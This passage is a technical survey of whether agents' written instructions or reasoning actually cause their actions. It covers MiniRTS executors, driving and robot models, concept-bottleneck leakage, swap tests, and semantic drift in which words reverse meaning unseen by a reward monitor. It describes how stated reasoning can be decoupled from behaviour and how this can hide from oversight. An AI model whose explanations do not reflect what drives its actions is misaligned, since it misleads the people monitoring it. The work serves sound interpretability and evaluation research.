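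direct effect = Σₘ [E(a | m, o₁) − E(a | m, o₀)] · I(m | o₀)

indirect effect = Σₘ E(a | m, o₀) · [I(m | o₁) − I(m | o₀)]

The direct effect compares the executor's behaviour in the two scenes for each possible message and weights the differences by how often the instructor writes that message in the original scene. The indirect effect holds the scene fixed for the executor and changes only how often the executor receives each message. These simple forms assume that nothing outside the graph affects both the message and the action.

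Pearl also defines a controlled direct effect, for which the experimenter fixes the mediator (here, the order) at a chosen value. This effect generally depends on which order is chosen, though in the example it is 0.65 for both "spearman" and "archer". It is useful to someone who plans to type the orders themselves, whereas the natural effects describe the agent as it runs with its own instructor.

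Natural effects are hard to measure in medicine. In Pearl's example, a drug causes headaches, patients take aspirin for them, and the aspirin may itself affect the disease. To find the drug's natural direct effect, researchers would have to give each patient the drug along with the amount of aspirin that patient would have taken without the drug, which would mean testing the same patient twice. Researchers can test a simulated agent twice by restarting it from a saved position, so they have less reason to rely on records of normal play.

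Those records would make this executor look better than it is. It trains the unit named in the order in 95% of cavalry scenes and 90% of dragon scenes, so if the two scenes are equally common, orders and actions agree 92.5% of the time. The next table compares it with three other invented executors with the same rate of agreement. Each pair of entries gives the chance that the executor trains a spearman when told "spearman" and when told "archer".

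| Executor | Facing cavalry | Facing a dragon | Direct effect | Effect through the words | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original example | 0.95, 0.75 | 0.30, 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 92.5% |
| Ignores the order | 0.95, 0.95 | 0.10, 0.10 | 0.85 | 0 | 92.5% |
| Ignores the scene | 0.95, 0.10 | 0.95, 0.10 | 0 | 0.85 | 92.5% |
| Needs both cavalry and the order | 0.95, 0.10 | 0.10, 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 92.5% |

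Only the executor that ignores the scene meets the strict condition. Agreement cannot distinguish it from the others because this instructor never pairs "archer" with cavalry or "spearman" with a dragon. Foutter and colleagues make a similar point about the consistency checks they use in training, noting that a model can produce perfectly consistent text while computing the action without using it.

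The executor that needs both cavalry and the order has a total effect of 0.85 but no direct or indirect effect. Showing cavalry has no effect while the order remains "archer", and neither does giving the order in front of a dragon. Pearl describes the same pattern in a patient who takes aspirin only when treated and benefits from the treatment only with aspirin. In the original example, the direct and indirect effects add up to the total only because changing the order makes the same difference, 0.20, in both scenes.

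Under Pearl's general rule, the total effect is the indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change. For the executor that needs both cavalry and the order "spearman", the indirect effect measured from the dragon scene is 0. Replacing cavalry with a dragon while the order stays at "spearman" lowers the chance by 0.85, so the total effect is 0 − (−0.85) = 0.85. An analyst who measured the effects only from the dragon scene would wrongly conclude that the order never mattered, so it is worth measuring them from each scene in turn.

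### Other routes to the action

The current view of the scene is the most obvious bypass, but usually not the only one. Earlier instructions can also affect what an agent does now. Hu and colleagues gave the MiniRTS executor the last five instructions because some, such as "keep scouting", still apply after the instructor has given a new one. The executor weights the five separately for each unit, so two soldiers can be acting on different instructions at the same moment. When the executor received only the current instruction, the win rate fell from 57.9% to 52.9%, and the executor became slightly worse at predicting what human players did.

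Earlier instructions that still influence the executor are in words, so a person can read them. But a display of only the latest instruction would omit part of what the executor is using. Someone who edits that instruction and sees no change in behaviour might also conclude that the executor ignores language, when it is following an earlier instruction.

The MiniRTS executor also receives the amount of money available and each unit's health and previous action. Hu and colleagues' network without instructions predicted human moves with a negative log-likelihood (a measure of error, where lower is better) of 3.15, compared with 2.88 for the best executor that also read instructions. These figures don't show what share of the executor's behaviour comes from the instructions, partly because the comparison doesn't include an executor that reads instructions without seeing the game.

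Driving models have similar extra inputs. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, list three besides the model's own reasoning: the camera frames, the car's recent motion, and text supplied with the scene. They also describe an earlier study in which Song and colleagues trained driving models with different inputs removed. Planning could remain strong without the generated reasoning, and even without the images, but it got worse without the supplied text. Because a separate model was trained for each condition, these results don't show what any one finished model relies on. They still suggest that the most influential input may not be the one a reader would expect.

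Some models pass hidden vectors alongside the text or in place of it. AutoVLA, one of the driving models in the study by Manalu and colleagues, generates its actions as a continuation of its written reasoning, so editing the reasoning directly changes the input it generates actions from. ORION also writes text, but its planner receives a vector from inside the language model instead of the text. That vector may reflect the text, but it can also carry information from the cameras that the model never put into words, so a person reading the text doesn't see what the planner receives.

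Removing one such route can leave others open. Wu and colleagues left out connections that would have let each stretch of movement be generated without their shared vectors, and they write that the movements must therefore draw on those vectors. Their design does force the vectors into the calculation, but their formula for the part that generates movements also includes the robot's observation, so the vectors are not the only route.

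In some systems the text doesn't affect the action. Manalu and colleagues left a driving model called OmniDrive out of their experiments because its trajectory predictor doesn't take the generated reasoning as an input. The graph for OmniDrive has arrows from the scene to both the text and the trajectory, but none from the text to the trajectory. The text can match the trajectory closely enough to predict it, but it can't have caused it.

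### Leakage in concept bottleneck models

Researchers have studied a closely related problem in image classifiers. A concept bottleneck model first scores an image for concepts that people understand, such as "black wings", and then predicts a label, such as the species of bird, from those scores. A user can inspect the scores and correct any that are wrong. The concepts come between what the system observes and what it decides, as the instruction does in a hierarchical agent.

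Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, say leakage occurs when "predictive signals bypass the concept bottleneck". Some of these signals are hidden in the concept scores. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define this kind of leakage by comparing how much a concept's true value reveals about the correct answer with how much the model's score for that concept reveals. If the score reveals more, it contains extra information.

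They give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as the tumour's grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the concepts represents. Training can lead the model to encode signs of spread in small variations in the grade score. A doctor who corrects the grade then changes the recommendation for reasons unrelated to grade.

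Parisini and colleagues regard one design as free of this problem. Its two parts learn separately, and it rounds each concept to yes or no before passing it on. The behaviour-cloned MiniRTS agent is similar in both respects, since its executor learned from human-written orders and its instructor picks whole sentences from a list. Hidden codes are therefore a smaller worry for this agent than for one whose parts learn together from reward, where even the choice between two sentences that mean the same thing could become a signal.

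Separate learning doesn't stop information from bypassing the concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) discusses models that give the label predictor some unrestricted information from the image as well as the concepts. The MiniRTS executor has the same structure, with the instruction in place of the concepts and the game state as the additional information.

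Espinosa Zarlenga argues that a bypass of this kind is often necessary, because a list of concepts rarely contains everything a task requires. On a bird-recognition task with an incomplete list of 22 concepts, a strict model was 47.61% accurate. A model with 500 extra values alongside the concepts was 73.31% accurate and recognised the concepts about as well. Correcting its concepts also improved its answers.

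The benefit depended on training. Some models with leakage barely responded to corrections until Espinosa Zarlenga added a penalty for wrong answers when all the concepts were set to their true values. This penalty trains the label predictor to use the corrected concepts even though other information is available. In the model that reached 73.31%, an average of 4.31 of the five most heavily weighted inputs for each species matched those of the strict model, compared with 2.01 without the penalty. A model with a bypass can therefore still rely heavily on the concepts, so finding a bypass in an agent's design does not prove that the executor ignores its instructions.

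The two papers disagree about whether leakage matters. Parisini and colleagues hold that it makes a model unsafe for uses such as medicine, because it hides the real grounds for the model's answers. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that when the list of concepts is incomplete, even a strict model can't fully explain its answers. This is a fair defence of building models with a bypass, but accepting it means accepting that the concepts are only part of the explanation. A designer who uses the same defence for an agent should accept that the instructions, too, only partly explain its behaviour. Both papers judge a model largely by what happens when someone changes its concepts, which Parisini and colleagues call the only robust indicator that such a model is interpretable.

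### Reading an architecture

A description of an agent's design shows which routes can influence the executor's actions, but not how much each one does. It can rule out some claims without an experiment. The following checks work backwards from the action.

1. List everything that enters the part that outputs the actions. If the instruction is not on the list and nothing on the list depends on it, as in OmniDrive, the instruction cannot be a cause.
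2. Find out whether the text itself arrives or a vector from the network that wrote it. If a person can type a replacement and the executor then receives only that replacement, the readable words are the real channel.
3. Take each thing the instructor might be responding to, such as enemy cavalry or a user's request, and look for another way it could reach the executor. The argument by construction holds only for those with no other way.
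4. Count how many earlier instructions the executor receives and how long they stay in its input. A log that is meant to explain an action should show all of them.
5. Look for inputs that let the agent continue what it was already doing, such as a unit's previous action or a car's recent motion.
6. Check whether the two parts learned separately or together, and whether the executor's training included different orders in the same scene. If every scene came with one order, training gave the executor little reason to tell the two apart.
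7. Decide which choice the instruction is supposed to settle, such as the type of unit or the direction of a turn, and look for routes from the scene to that choice. Routes that affect only the aim or timing are usually harmless.

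## Testing whether the executor acts on the instruction

A list of the executor's inputs shows what could influence its actions. To find out whether the instruction does, someone has to change it. In a swap test, a researcher replaces the instruction, keeps everything else the executor receives the same, and checks whether the action changes. For MiniRTS, the procedure would be:

1. Play until the instructor writes "build a spearman". Save the position, the earlier instructions that the executor still receives, and the random seed (the number that fixes the outcome of the executor's chance choices).
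2. Let the executor act, and record the action.
3. Go back to the saved position and insert the same instruction by hand. The action should be the same. If it differs, the method of inserting text is disturbing the executor.
4. Go back again, insert a different instruction, such as "build an archer", and let the executor act with the same seed.
5. Measure how far the new action differs from the old one.
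6. Repeat this for many positions and several seeds. In each position, list the orders the executor could carry out and draw the replacement from that list at random.

Without a fixed seed, two runs could differ by chance alone. A researcher who can read the executor's probabilities doesn't need to sample, because comparing E(a | m, o) with E(a | m′, o) directly gives the effect of changing *m* to *m′*. The comparison is cleanest for the first action after the swap, because once the runs diverge, the executor is also responding to different positions. But an instruction like "keep scouting" takes many steps to have its effect, so testing it requires letting the game continue without new instructions.

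### Controls

A changed action alone doesn't show that the executor responded to the meaning of the new instruction, because a neural network can react to any change in its input. Manalu and colleagues included several controls for this in their swap tests on driving models.

One control is a paraphrase, which changes the wording and keeps the meaning. If "slow down for the cyclist" and "reduce speed because of the cyclist" lead to paths a metre apart, a one-metre change after a real edit means little. Manalu and colleagues therefore subtract the paraphrase's effect in each scene *s*:

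Δ(s) = D(a_edit, a_own) − D(a_paraphrase, a_own)

Here a_own is the path the model produces from its own text, and D is the distance between two paths, measured both as the average distance between corresponding points and as the distance between the endpoints. Researchers normally use these measures to compare a model's path with a human driver's. In this test both paths come from the same model, so a large value means that the edit had an effect, not that the car drove badly.

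The subtraction can understate the effect of meaning in a model that is very sensitive to wording. If rewording alone shifts the endpoint by 0.3 metres, and the change of meaning shifts it a further 0.4 metres at right angles, the edited path ends 0.5 metres from the original. Subtracting 0.3 from 0.5 gives an effect of meaning of only 0.2 metres, rather than 0.4.

The filler test replaces the words with the same length of meaningless tokens, such as full stops and line breaks, to check whether any text will do. Deletion removes the text. If both change the path a lot but reversing the meaning hardly changes it, the model needs some reasoning-like text in its input but makes little use of the content.

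Deleting the instruction is the easiest of these tests to run, but its results are also the easiest to misread. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) warn in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* that neural networks may fail on inputs unlike those they trained on, so an agent's performance can drop when its messages are removed "even if the messages contain no useful information". A MiniRTS executor may therefore play badly with a blank instruction because it never learned how to handle one.

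As a last control, Manalu and colleagues also blank the camera images and express each effect of the text as a percentage of the change this causes. The percentage makes models easier to compare, because a shift of half a metre might be large for one model and small for another. But a car with no images is in a very unfamiliar situation too, and its path may change wildly for that reason. A text effect of 20% therefore doesn't mean that the text accounts for a fifth of the path. It would be more informative to compare the text's effect with the difference between the model's paths when it actually turns left and when it actually turns right.

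### Signalling and listening

Lowe and colleagues' main distinction, between positive signalling and positive listening, was drawn for agents that invent their own signals but applies equally to agents that use English. An agent shows positive signalling if its messages are statistically related to what it observes or does. It shows positive listening if some message from another agent changes its behaviour, compared with receiving no message. In a hierarchical agent, positive signalling is a property of the instructor and positive listening of the executor. As the review *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) points out, a receiver can ignore even very informative messages.

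Lowe and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train agents on a simple two-player game. In each round, the players saw a new random table of payoffs, exchanged messages, and then acted at the same time. Each player's messages came to predict its own next action, as if it were announcing its plans to the other player. Lowe and colleagues then trained new players, replacing every message with a random one before it was delivered. The messages these players sent predicted their own actions just as well. In the smallest games, the measure of this relationship was 0.202 when the real messages were delivered and 0.198 when they were replaced.

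The messages tended to reflect the actions because both were computed from the same layers, which had learned to sort situations by which action was best. This happened even when the part of the network that produced messages received no training. With separate networks for messages and actions, the measure fell to 0.028. Many driving models and some robot models also produce words and movements from one network, so the two can match for the same reason, in addition to any match that comes from the training data.

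To measure listening, Lowe and colleagues propose the *causal influence of communication*. In the notation for instructor and executor, its value in situation *o* is

CIC(o) = Σₘ Σₐ I(m | o) · E(a | m, o) · log [E(a | m, o) / P(a | o)]

P(a | o) is the chance of action *a* averaged over all the messages the instructor might write. The logarithm compares the chance of an action under one message with that average. If the message makes no difference, the two are always equal and the sum is zero. The sum is computed separately for each situation, then averaged over situations. An earlier measure pooled all the situations first. It could completely fail to detect that a player was responding to messages, because a player whose response to every message depends on the payoffs may still take each action equally often overall.

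In the original experiment, 89.3% of the smallest games and 99.9% of the largest scored within 2% of the value that indicates no influence. The players could work out each other's likely actions from the payoffs, so the messages were redundant. The order could be redundant for the MiniRTS executor too, because the executor sees the cavalry that prompted it.

The formula weights each message by how often the instructor would write it in that situation. If the instructor always writes "build a spearman" when facing cavalry, the score there is zero even if the executor obeys every order, because messages that never vary can't explain variation in the actions. A researcher can avoid this by weighting every order in a fixed list equally. With two orders, the highest possible score is 1 bit. For example, an executor facing cavalry might train a spearman with probability 0.95 when told to. If it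 still trains a spearman with probability 0.75 when told to train an archer, the score is 0.06 bits. If it does so with probability 0.10 instead, the score is 0.62 bits.

Positive listening is also easy to satisfy. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) calls it "a relatively weak demand" and adds a stricter version. Under the basic definition, an executor that freezes whenever it receives no text would count as a listener, even if it ignored what the text said. Swapping one real instruction for another is therefore more informative than deleting the instruction.

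### Text edits on four driving models

Manalu and colleagues tested AutoVLA and ORION on 799 scenes from DriveLM, a collection of driving scenes with written annotations. They also tested AutoVLA and two NVIDIA models, Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5, on 349 events from PhysicalAI-AV, a set of recorded drives released by NVIDIA. Each Alpamayo model writes one sentence that gives a manoeuvre and its cause, and a separate component then generates the path. The two have the same design, but Alpamayo-1.5 had additional training by reinforcement learning.

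Three kinds of edit changed the decision in the text. In the first, a language model rewrote the decision, so that "nudge left" for a truck on the right became "nudge right" for a truck on the left. In the second, a fixed template negated the decision, so that stopping for a pedestrian became driving on because the path was clear. The third replaced the decision with one from another scene. A second language model classified the decisions by speed and direction to make sure that the new decision differed from the original.

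The table shows how far the path moved on average, minus the movement caused by a paraphrase, as a percentage of the movement caused by blanking the cameras.

| Model and scenes | Text deleted | Filler text | Decision from another scene | Decision negated | Decision rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19.0 | 16.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 8.3 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7.4 | 8.0 | 0.9 | 4.4 | −0.7 |
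| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 25.9 | 17.1 | 4.3 | 1.4 | 10.1 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 6.8 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 14.9 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.2 | 3.0 | 14.5 | 18.3 | 19.5 |

AutoVLA and ORION reacted more to missing or meaningless text than to text with a different meaning. ORION's negative figure means that reversing the decision moved the path slightly less than rewording it. In Alpamayo-1.5, by contrast, deleting the sentence had almost no effect, but all three changes of meaning moved the path by 14% to 20% of the camera-blanking effect. In the strongest case, the path moved by an average of 0.64 metres and its endpoint by about 2.1 metres. Alpamayo-R1 responded clearly to only one of the three changes of meaning, so a test using only one kind of edit could have grouped it with either Alpamayo-1.5 or the other two models.

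These figures are good evidence that Alpamayo-1.5's path depends on the content of its reasoning. The evidence that AutoVLA and ORION disregard content is weaker, because the edits covered less of their text. Manalu and colleagues edited the whole sentence for the Alpamayo models, but only the block that gives the reason for the action for AutoVLA, and only the justification that follows the recommended action for ORION. The rest of the text presumably still pointed to the original decision, so even a path that depended on all of the text might have changed little. Deletion may have had a larger effect partly because it removed more text. The rewritten decision still moved AutoVLA's path by 8% to 10%, so the content of its reasoning has some effect.

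The distances also have no direction. They show that Alpamayo-1.5's path moved when its sentence changed from "nudge left" to "nudge right", but not whether it moved to the right.

### Stated direction

Manalu and colleagues also compared the unedited text with the unedited path. For scenes where a model's text gave its planned direction as left or right, they checked which side of its starting line the path ended on.

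AutoVLA's path ended on the stated side in 187 of 202 DriveLM scenes (93%) and 66 of 74 PhysicalAI-AV scenes (89%). The rates for Alpamayo-1.5 (71 of 155 scenes, or 46%) and Alpamayo-R1 (59 of 121, or 49%) were about what chance would give. The median endpoints for "left" and "right" were 7.06 metres apart for AutoVLA on DriveLM, but only 0.01 metres apart for Alpamayo-1.5 and 0.27 metres apart for Alpamayo-R1. ORION's output included a direction in too few scenes to support a conclusion.

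On the same set of drives, AutoVLA's driving agrees with its words more often than Alpamayo-1.5's does (89% versus 46%), but the content of those words affects its driving less (1% to 10% versus 14% to 20%). Someone who measured only agreement would have chosen AutoVLA as the model whose words explain its driving.

One possible reason is that AutoVLA receives a driving instruction as input. If that instruction calls for a left turn, the model can write "left" in its reasoning and steer left without the reasoning affecting the path. Editing the reasoning leaves the driving instruction in place, so the car still turns left. Manalu and colleagues did not test this, but could by swapping the driving instruction and the reasoning separately.

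The side a path ends on may be a poor measure for the Alpamayo models, though. Much of their text describes small movements, such as nudging right to clear a barricade. On a road that bends left, a car can nudge right within its lane and still finish well to the left of where it started. It can also pass the obstacle and return to the middle of the lane before the predicted path ends. In both cases the test counts correct text as wrong.

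Bends in the road can't be the whole explanation, because AutoVLA reached 89% on the same recordings. But the two models stated directions in different scenes, and the 155 scenes for Alpamayo-1.5 may include many slight nudges where AutoVLA stated no direction. The medians are somewhat better evidence than the counts, because left and right bends should roughly cancel out over many scenes, but they don't help if the car has already returned to its lane.

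A fairer measure would compare the path with the centre of the lane as the car passes the obstacle. Another option is to combine the two experiments by inserting "nudge left" and "nudge right" in the same scene and checking whether the first path lies to the left of the second. The bend in the road affects both paths equally, so it wouldn't distort the comparison. Until someone runs such a test, the 46% is good evidence that a listener can't predict Alpamayo-1.5's final position from its words, but only moderate evidence that the car fails to carry out the stated action.

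### Comparing models trained with and without text

Many researchers train one model with instructions and another without, then compare the results, instead of editing the instructions after training. Lowe and colleagues recommend this method for finding out whether a communication channel improves performance, since each model is tested only on the kind of input it was trained on.

In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained one standard vision-language-action (VLA) robot model on images and instructions and another on images alone, then measured how often each completed its task in simulation. They used 24 tasks from the RoboCasa benchmark and all four subsets of the LIBERO benchmark.

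| Test set | With instructions | Without instructions |
|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa | 47.8% | 44.6% |
| LIBERO Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| LIBERO Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| LIBERO Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| LIBERO Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

In all but the last row, the robot does nearly as well without being told what to do. Lian and colleagues attribute this to the way researchers collect robot data. An operator repeats one task in one scene, so a cabinet in view almost always means "open the cabinet". They express the problem as a bound on information:

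Info(m; a | o) ≤ H(m | o)

The left side measures how much the instruction reveals about the action to someone who already knows the scene. The right side measures how uncertain the instruction is once the scene is known. If every scene comes with only one instruction, the right side is zero, so the left side must be zero too. For an instructor and an executor, the left side equals the causal influence of communication, averaged over situations.

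The bound shows that training on such data gives the model no incentive to use the words of the instruction, and that one can't tell from records of normal operation whether it uses them. Lian and colleagues go slightly too far in concluding that such data prevents a model from learning to depend on the instruction. The bound concerns only instructions that occur naturally in each scene, so it would also hold for an executor that obeyed any order, because nobody would ever give it an unexpected one.

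The 44.6% result has a similar limitation. It shows that a robot can do without instructions, but the robot that scored 47.8% is a different model and may still rely heavily on its instructions. Only changing that model's own instructions would show whether it does.

#### Driving models that reason before planning

The same caution applies to driving. In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) built about 50,000 driving examples, each with written reasoning that fits the human driver's path, and trained versions of several models with different inputs missing. The version that wrote its reasoning first scored 92.56 out of 100 for planning, compared with 92.58 for one that wrote no reasoning and 92.92 for one with neither reasoning nor images. Removing the text about the car's speed, recent positions and route cut the score to 54.56, although the drop was smaller, from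 92.38 to 79.19, when the simulated car followed its own plans. Further reinforcement learning on the accuracy of the plans didn't make the reasoning matter to the plans.

Song and colleagues therefore propose the Reasoning-Planning Decoupling Hypothesis, that training produces the reasoning as a by-product and the plan comes from shortcuts in the text about the car. The current version of the study includes a test on a single finished model, which Manalu and colleagues thought it lacked. Song and colleagues replaced the decision in one model's reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene and let the model continue to its plan. The score fell from 92.56 to 92.39.

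This is a real swap test, but the score measures its result coarsely. The score consists largely of pass/fail checks with generous limits. For example, a path counts as a miss only when it strays more than 6 metres from the human driver's within three seconds. The swap could therefore have shifted the path by several metres in many scenes without lowering the score. Reporting the distance between the paths before and after the swap, as Manalu and colleagues do, would have been more convincing.

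Song and colleagues also ran the opposite test, changing a competing input and checking whether the text changed. They mirrored the sideways part of the car's recorded movement, so that a history of drifting left became one of drifting right, and changed nothing else. The planned manoeuvre reversed, but in every example they inspected from the model that writes its reasoning, the text still supported the original direction. This is stronger evidence for decoupling than the scores, because the plan and the text came from the same model in the same scene and responded differently to the same change.

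#### Robots that train on reasoning and then omit it

Writing out reasoning can also improve a robot without affecting its actions at the time. *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* (Chen, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) considers three explanations of why robots that write reasoning perform better. Learning to write it might improve the network's internal representation of the scene, the text might make the actions easier to learn, or the extra tokens might let the network do more computation.

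They tested the last explanation with empty "thinking tokens", which did not improve performance. To test the first, they trained a robot on reasoning but left the reasoning out of some examples, so that the finished model could act without writing anything. On a simulated benchmark of 90 tasks, this robot and one that always wrote its reasoning both succeeded about 90% of the time, clearly better than a standard VLA. In tests on a real robot, the version that wrote its reasoning did best, but the versions that skipped it also beat the standard VLA and ran about three times as fast.

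Whether a robot needs to write its reasoning before acting therefore depends on the setting. The simulated result is more useful for judging explanations. Chen and colleagues show that much of the increase in success rate from adding written reasoning can remain when the robot writes nothing, so the increase alone doesn't show that the robot acts on what it writes.

#### The gap in MiniRTS

Hu and colleagues also trained separate networks for MiniRTS, which had a loss of 3.15 without instructions and 2.88 with them. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the human's recorded move, so the gap of 0.27 means that these moves were about 1.3 times as probable on average with instructions (e^0.27 ≈ 1.31).

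If both networks predicted as well as possible, the gap would equal the information that a human instruction carries about the human's action beyond what the game state already reveals. Both networks are imperfect, so 0.27 is an estimate that could be too high or too low. A positive gap is expected because the human instructor had plans that weren't visible on the map.

The gap therefore reflects the people in the data more than the agent. It shows that there was something to learn from the instructions and that the second network learned some of it. It doesn't show how the finished executor responds to the artificial instructor, which chooses among 500 common sentences and may be easier to predict from the game state than a person is. Hu and colleagues also report a loss of 3.05 for the executor that treated each instruction as an arbitrary symbol, so about 0.10 of the gap didn't require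 understanding the words. That share might have been larger if this executor had not grouped rare instructions together as "unknown".

Their remark that the executor sometimes acts without instructions is consistent with this. The game state alone can trigger some actions, but the executor could still follow instructions when it has them. Jacob and colleagues later tried an instructor that chooses instructions at random, but a position-by-position swap test on the MiniRTS executor would be easy to run and would test this more directly.

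### Scenes where the words could make a difference

The main objection to swap tests is that a good executor should often ignore the new text. When Manalu and colleagues changed a sentence about stopping for a pedestrian into a claim that the road was clear, the pedestrian was still in the camera images, so a car that drove on would be dangerous. If the scene already determines what to do, or contradicts the edited text, it is a sign of good design that the edit has little effect on behaviour.

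This is right about design, but it doesn't make the explanation faithful. If the car would have stopped whatever its text said, the sentence about the pedestrian didn't make it stop, even if it describes the stop correctly and names the right cause.

The objection does weaken a general conclusion. An executor might ignore its text when a pedestrian is ahead but follow it closely at an empty junction, and an average taken mostly over scenes that leave little choice of action would hide this difference. Such scenes could partly explain why AutoVLA responded little to changes in the text's meaning. They are unlikely to explain it fully, because Alpamayo-1.5 responded much more on the same set of drives.

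LIBERO Goal meets the objection by pairing the same scene with different instructions. Its scenes contain several bowls, a stove and a drawer, and the instruction may be "put bowl in drawer" or "put bowl on stove". The robot with instructions completed 97.4% of these tasks, which it could hardly have done without using the words, since the scene doesn't reveal the task. Lian and colleagues trained a single model on all four LIBERO subsets, so this is the same robot that seemed to gain nothing from instructions on LIBERO Object. Testing it only in scenes with one sensible action would have been badly misleading.

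A researcher can look for open scenes of this kind in recordings, which may show that people in similar situations made different choices. A model trained without text can also help sort scenes. The scene is enough to determine the action when the model gives one action nearly all the probability, but the instruction can affect the choice when the model divides its probability between two actions.

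In MiniRTS, a suitable test position would have an enemy with both cavalry and dragons, and an agent with a barracks, a workshop and enough resources for only one more soldier. The barracks produces spearmen and the workshop produces archers, and either would be a reasonable choice. If the executor trains a spearman under "build a spearman" and an archer under "build an archer", it is acting on the instruction. If it trains a spearman both times, its failure to follow the second instruction can't be explained by an archer being a poor choice.

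The researcher should choose the replacement instruction as carefully as the scene, because an instruction borrowed from another scene may mention things that aren't in this one. One of Manalu and colleagues' examples replaces a sentence about speed bumps with one about keeping a distance from the vehicle in front, but there may be no such vehicle. Ideally, both instructions appear in the executor's training data with scenes like the test scene, so that neither combination is new. The researcher should choose the scenes before looking at any swap results, to avoid picking those that happen to give the desired answer. It also helps to report settled and open scenes separately, because users need to know when the instruction affects behaviour.

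### Robots with a separate planner

There appear to be no published swap tests on two-part robots, the closest modern relatives of the MiniRTS agent. The results for driving models may not carry over to them. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot models, notes that reasoning within a single policy does not necessarily create a hierarchical interface. A model that has just written a sentence may still have access to everything that led to it, whereas a separate executor may receive only the sentence and its own observations.

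Separating the planner from the executor also makes the test easier. The executor in *τ0-VLA* (2026) receives camera images, the robot's joint states and a language command, which is the subtask the planner has just written. A researcher could put a plate and a cup within equal reach, stop the robot after the planner writes "pick up the plate", and send the executor "pick up the cup" instead.

Some existing evidence comes close to this. The executor in Hi Robot carried out an expert human's commands with almost no errors, and *Physical AI* describes a robot called RT-H that learns from people's corrections to commands such as "move arm forward". But in both cases the person chose words that suited the scene, or stepped in because something was going wrong, so the robot could have been responding partly to the scene.

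A swap test can mislead if the executor can't carry out the new command. In *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* (2026), whenever the planner wrote "grasp the screw", the executor picked up some other object because it didn't recognise the screw. A researcher who replaced a different command with "grasp the screw" and saw no sensible change might have concluded that the robot was ignoring language. The paper suggests that "move up and left" would probably have worked. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) similarly argues that a planner should learn which commands its executor can carry out and eventually issue only those. Before swapping two commands, a researcher should therefore measure how often the executor carries out each one when it fits the scene, and discard any command that it can't follow even then.

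## Testing whether the words keep their ordinary meaning

Suppose a MiniRTS executor trains a swordman whenever it receives the order "build a spearman", and a spearman whenever it receives "build a swordman". A swap test would correctly show that the executor acts on the instruction, because swapping the two orders always changes the action, but a person who reads the orders would predict the wrong unit every time.

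This executor has undergone semantic drift, since its words no longer have the effects their ordinary meaning would suggest. Messages in ordinary language are supposed to be readable "without an additional decoding step" (*A MARL Centered Reference Architecture for Large Language Model Augmentation*, 2026). After semantic drift, readers need that step again, but they may not realise it because the messages still look like English.

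### A game with two messages

Jacob and colleagues use a Lewis signalling game to explain how drift can arise. An instructor sees a triangle or a square, with equal probability, and sends "push red" or "push blue". The executor sees the message but not the shape, and presses a red or a blue button. The pair earns a reward of 1 for pressing red after a triangle or blue after a square, and 0 otherwise.

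Let *p* be the chance that the instructor sends the conventional message, which is "push red" for a triangle and "push blue" for a square. Let *q* be the chance that the executor presses the button that the message names. The pair can earn the reward in two ways. Either both players use the words conventionally, or both reverse them and the two reversals cancel out. The expected reward is therefore

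J = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

It equals 1 when *p* and *q* are both 1 or both 0. The reward does not favour English over its exact reverse, so the outcome depends on where training starts.

Reinforcement learning adjusts each probability in the direction that increases the expected reward. The slopes are

∂J/∂p = 2q − 1

∂J/∂q = 2p − 1

The instructor sends the correct word with probability *p*, and the executor reads it correctly with probability *q*. If *q* is above one half, 2*q* − 1 is positive and the instructor gains by using the words correctly. If *p* is below one half, 2*p* − 1 is negative and the executor gains by reading the words backwards. When both conditions hold, each player is adapting to the other, and whether the words keep their ordinary meaning depends on which adapts faster.

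The two slopes sum to 2(p + q − 1), so p + q − 1 changes at a rate of twice its own value. It grows if it starts above zero and becomes more negative if it starts below. The difference between the slopes is −2(p − q), so the gap between the players closes over time. Both probabilities therefore end at 1 if p + q starts above 1, and at 0 if it starts below. Jacob and colleagues prove this in the limit of very small training steps.

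For example, if an instructor uses the conventional word 20% of the time and an executor reads words correctly 70% of the time, the two rates sum to 0.9, so the meanings will reverse.

| Stage of training | p | q | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| The executor falls to chance | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The instructor reaches zero | 0 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| End | 0 | 0 | 1 |

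The instructor's English improves at first, from 0.20 to 0.28. But the executor adapts faster, because 0.20 is further from one half than 0.70 is. Once *q* drops below one half, the instructor also gains by reversing the words. By the end, "push red" makes the executor press blue. The reward rises throughout, so a researcher who monitored only the reward would see nothing wrong.

The value of *p* reflects strategy as well as language. An instructor might use "red" and "blue" correctly but write "push blue" for a triangle when the right button is red. The executor could then increase the reward by doing the opposite. Drift can therefore begin even when the instructor uses words in their ordinary sense, if its orders are bad. It can't begin in this game when *p* and *q* both start above one half, because their sum is then greater than 1. If the same holds for larger agents, a behaviour-cloned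 agent is most at risk of drift where the human orders it learned from are usually mistakes.

### One executor with two instructors

As a remedy, Jacob and colleagues train one executor with several instructors that have different tasks. They took the idea from human languages, in which words tend to survive when many people use them often.

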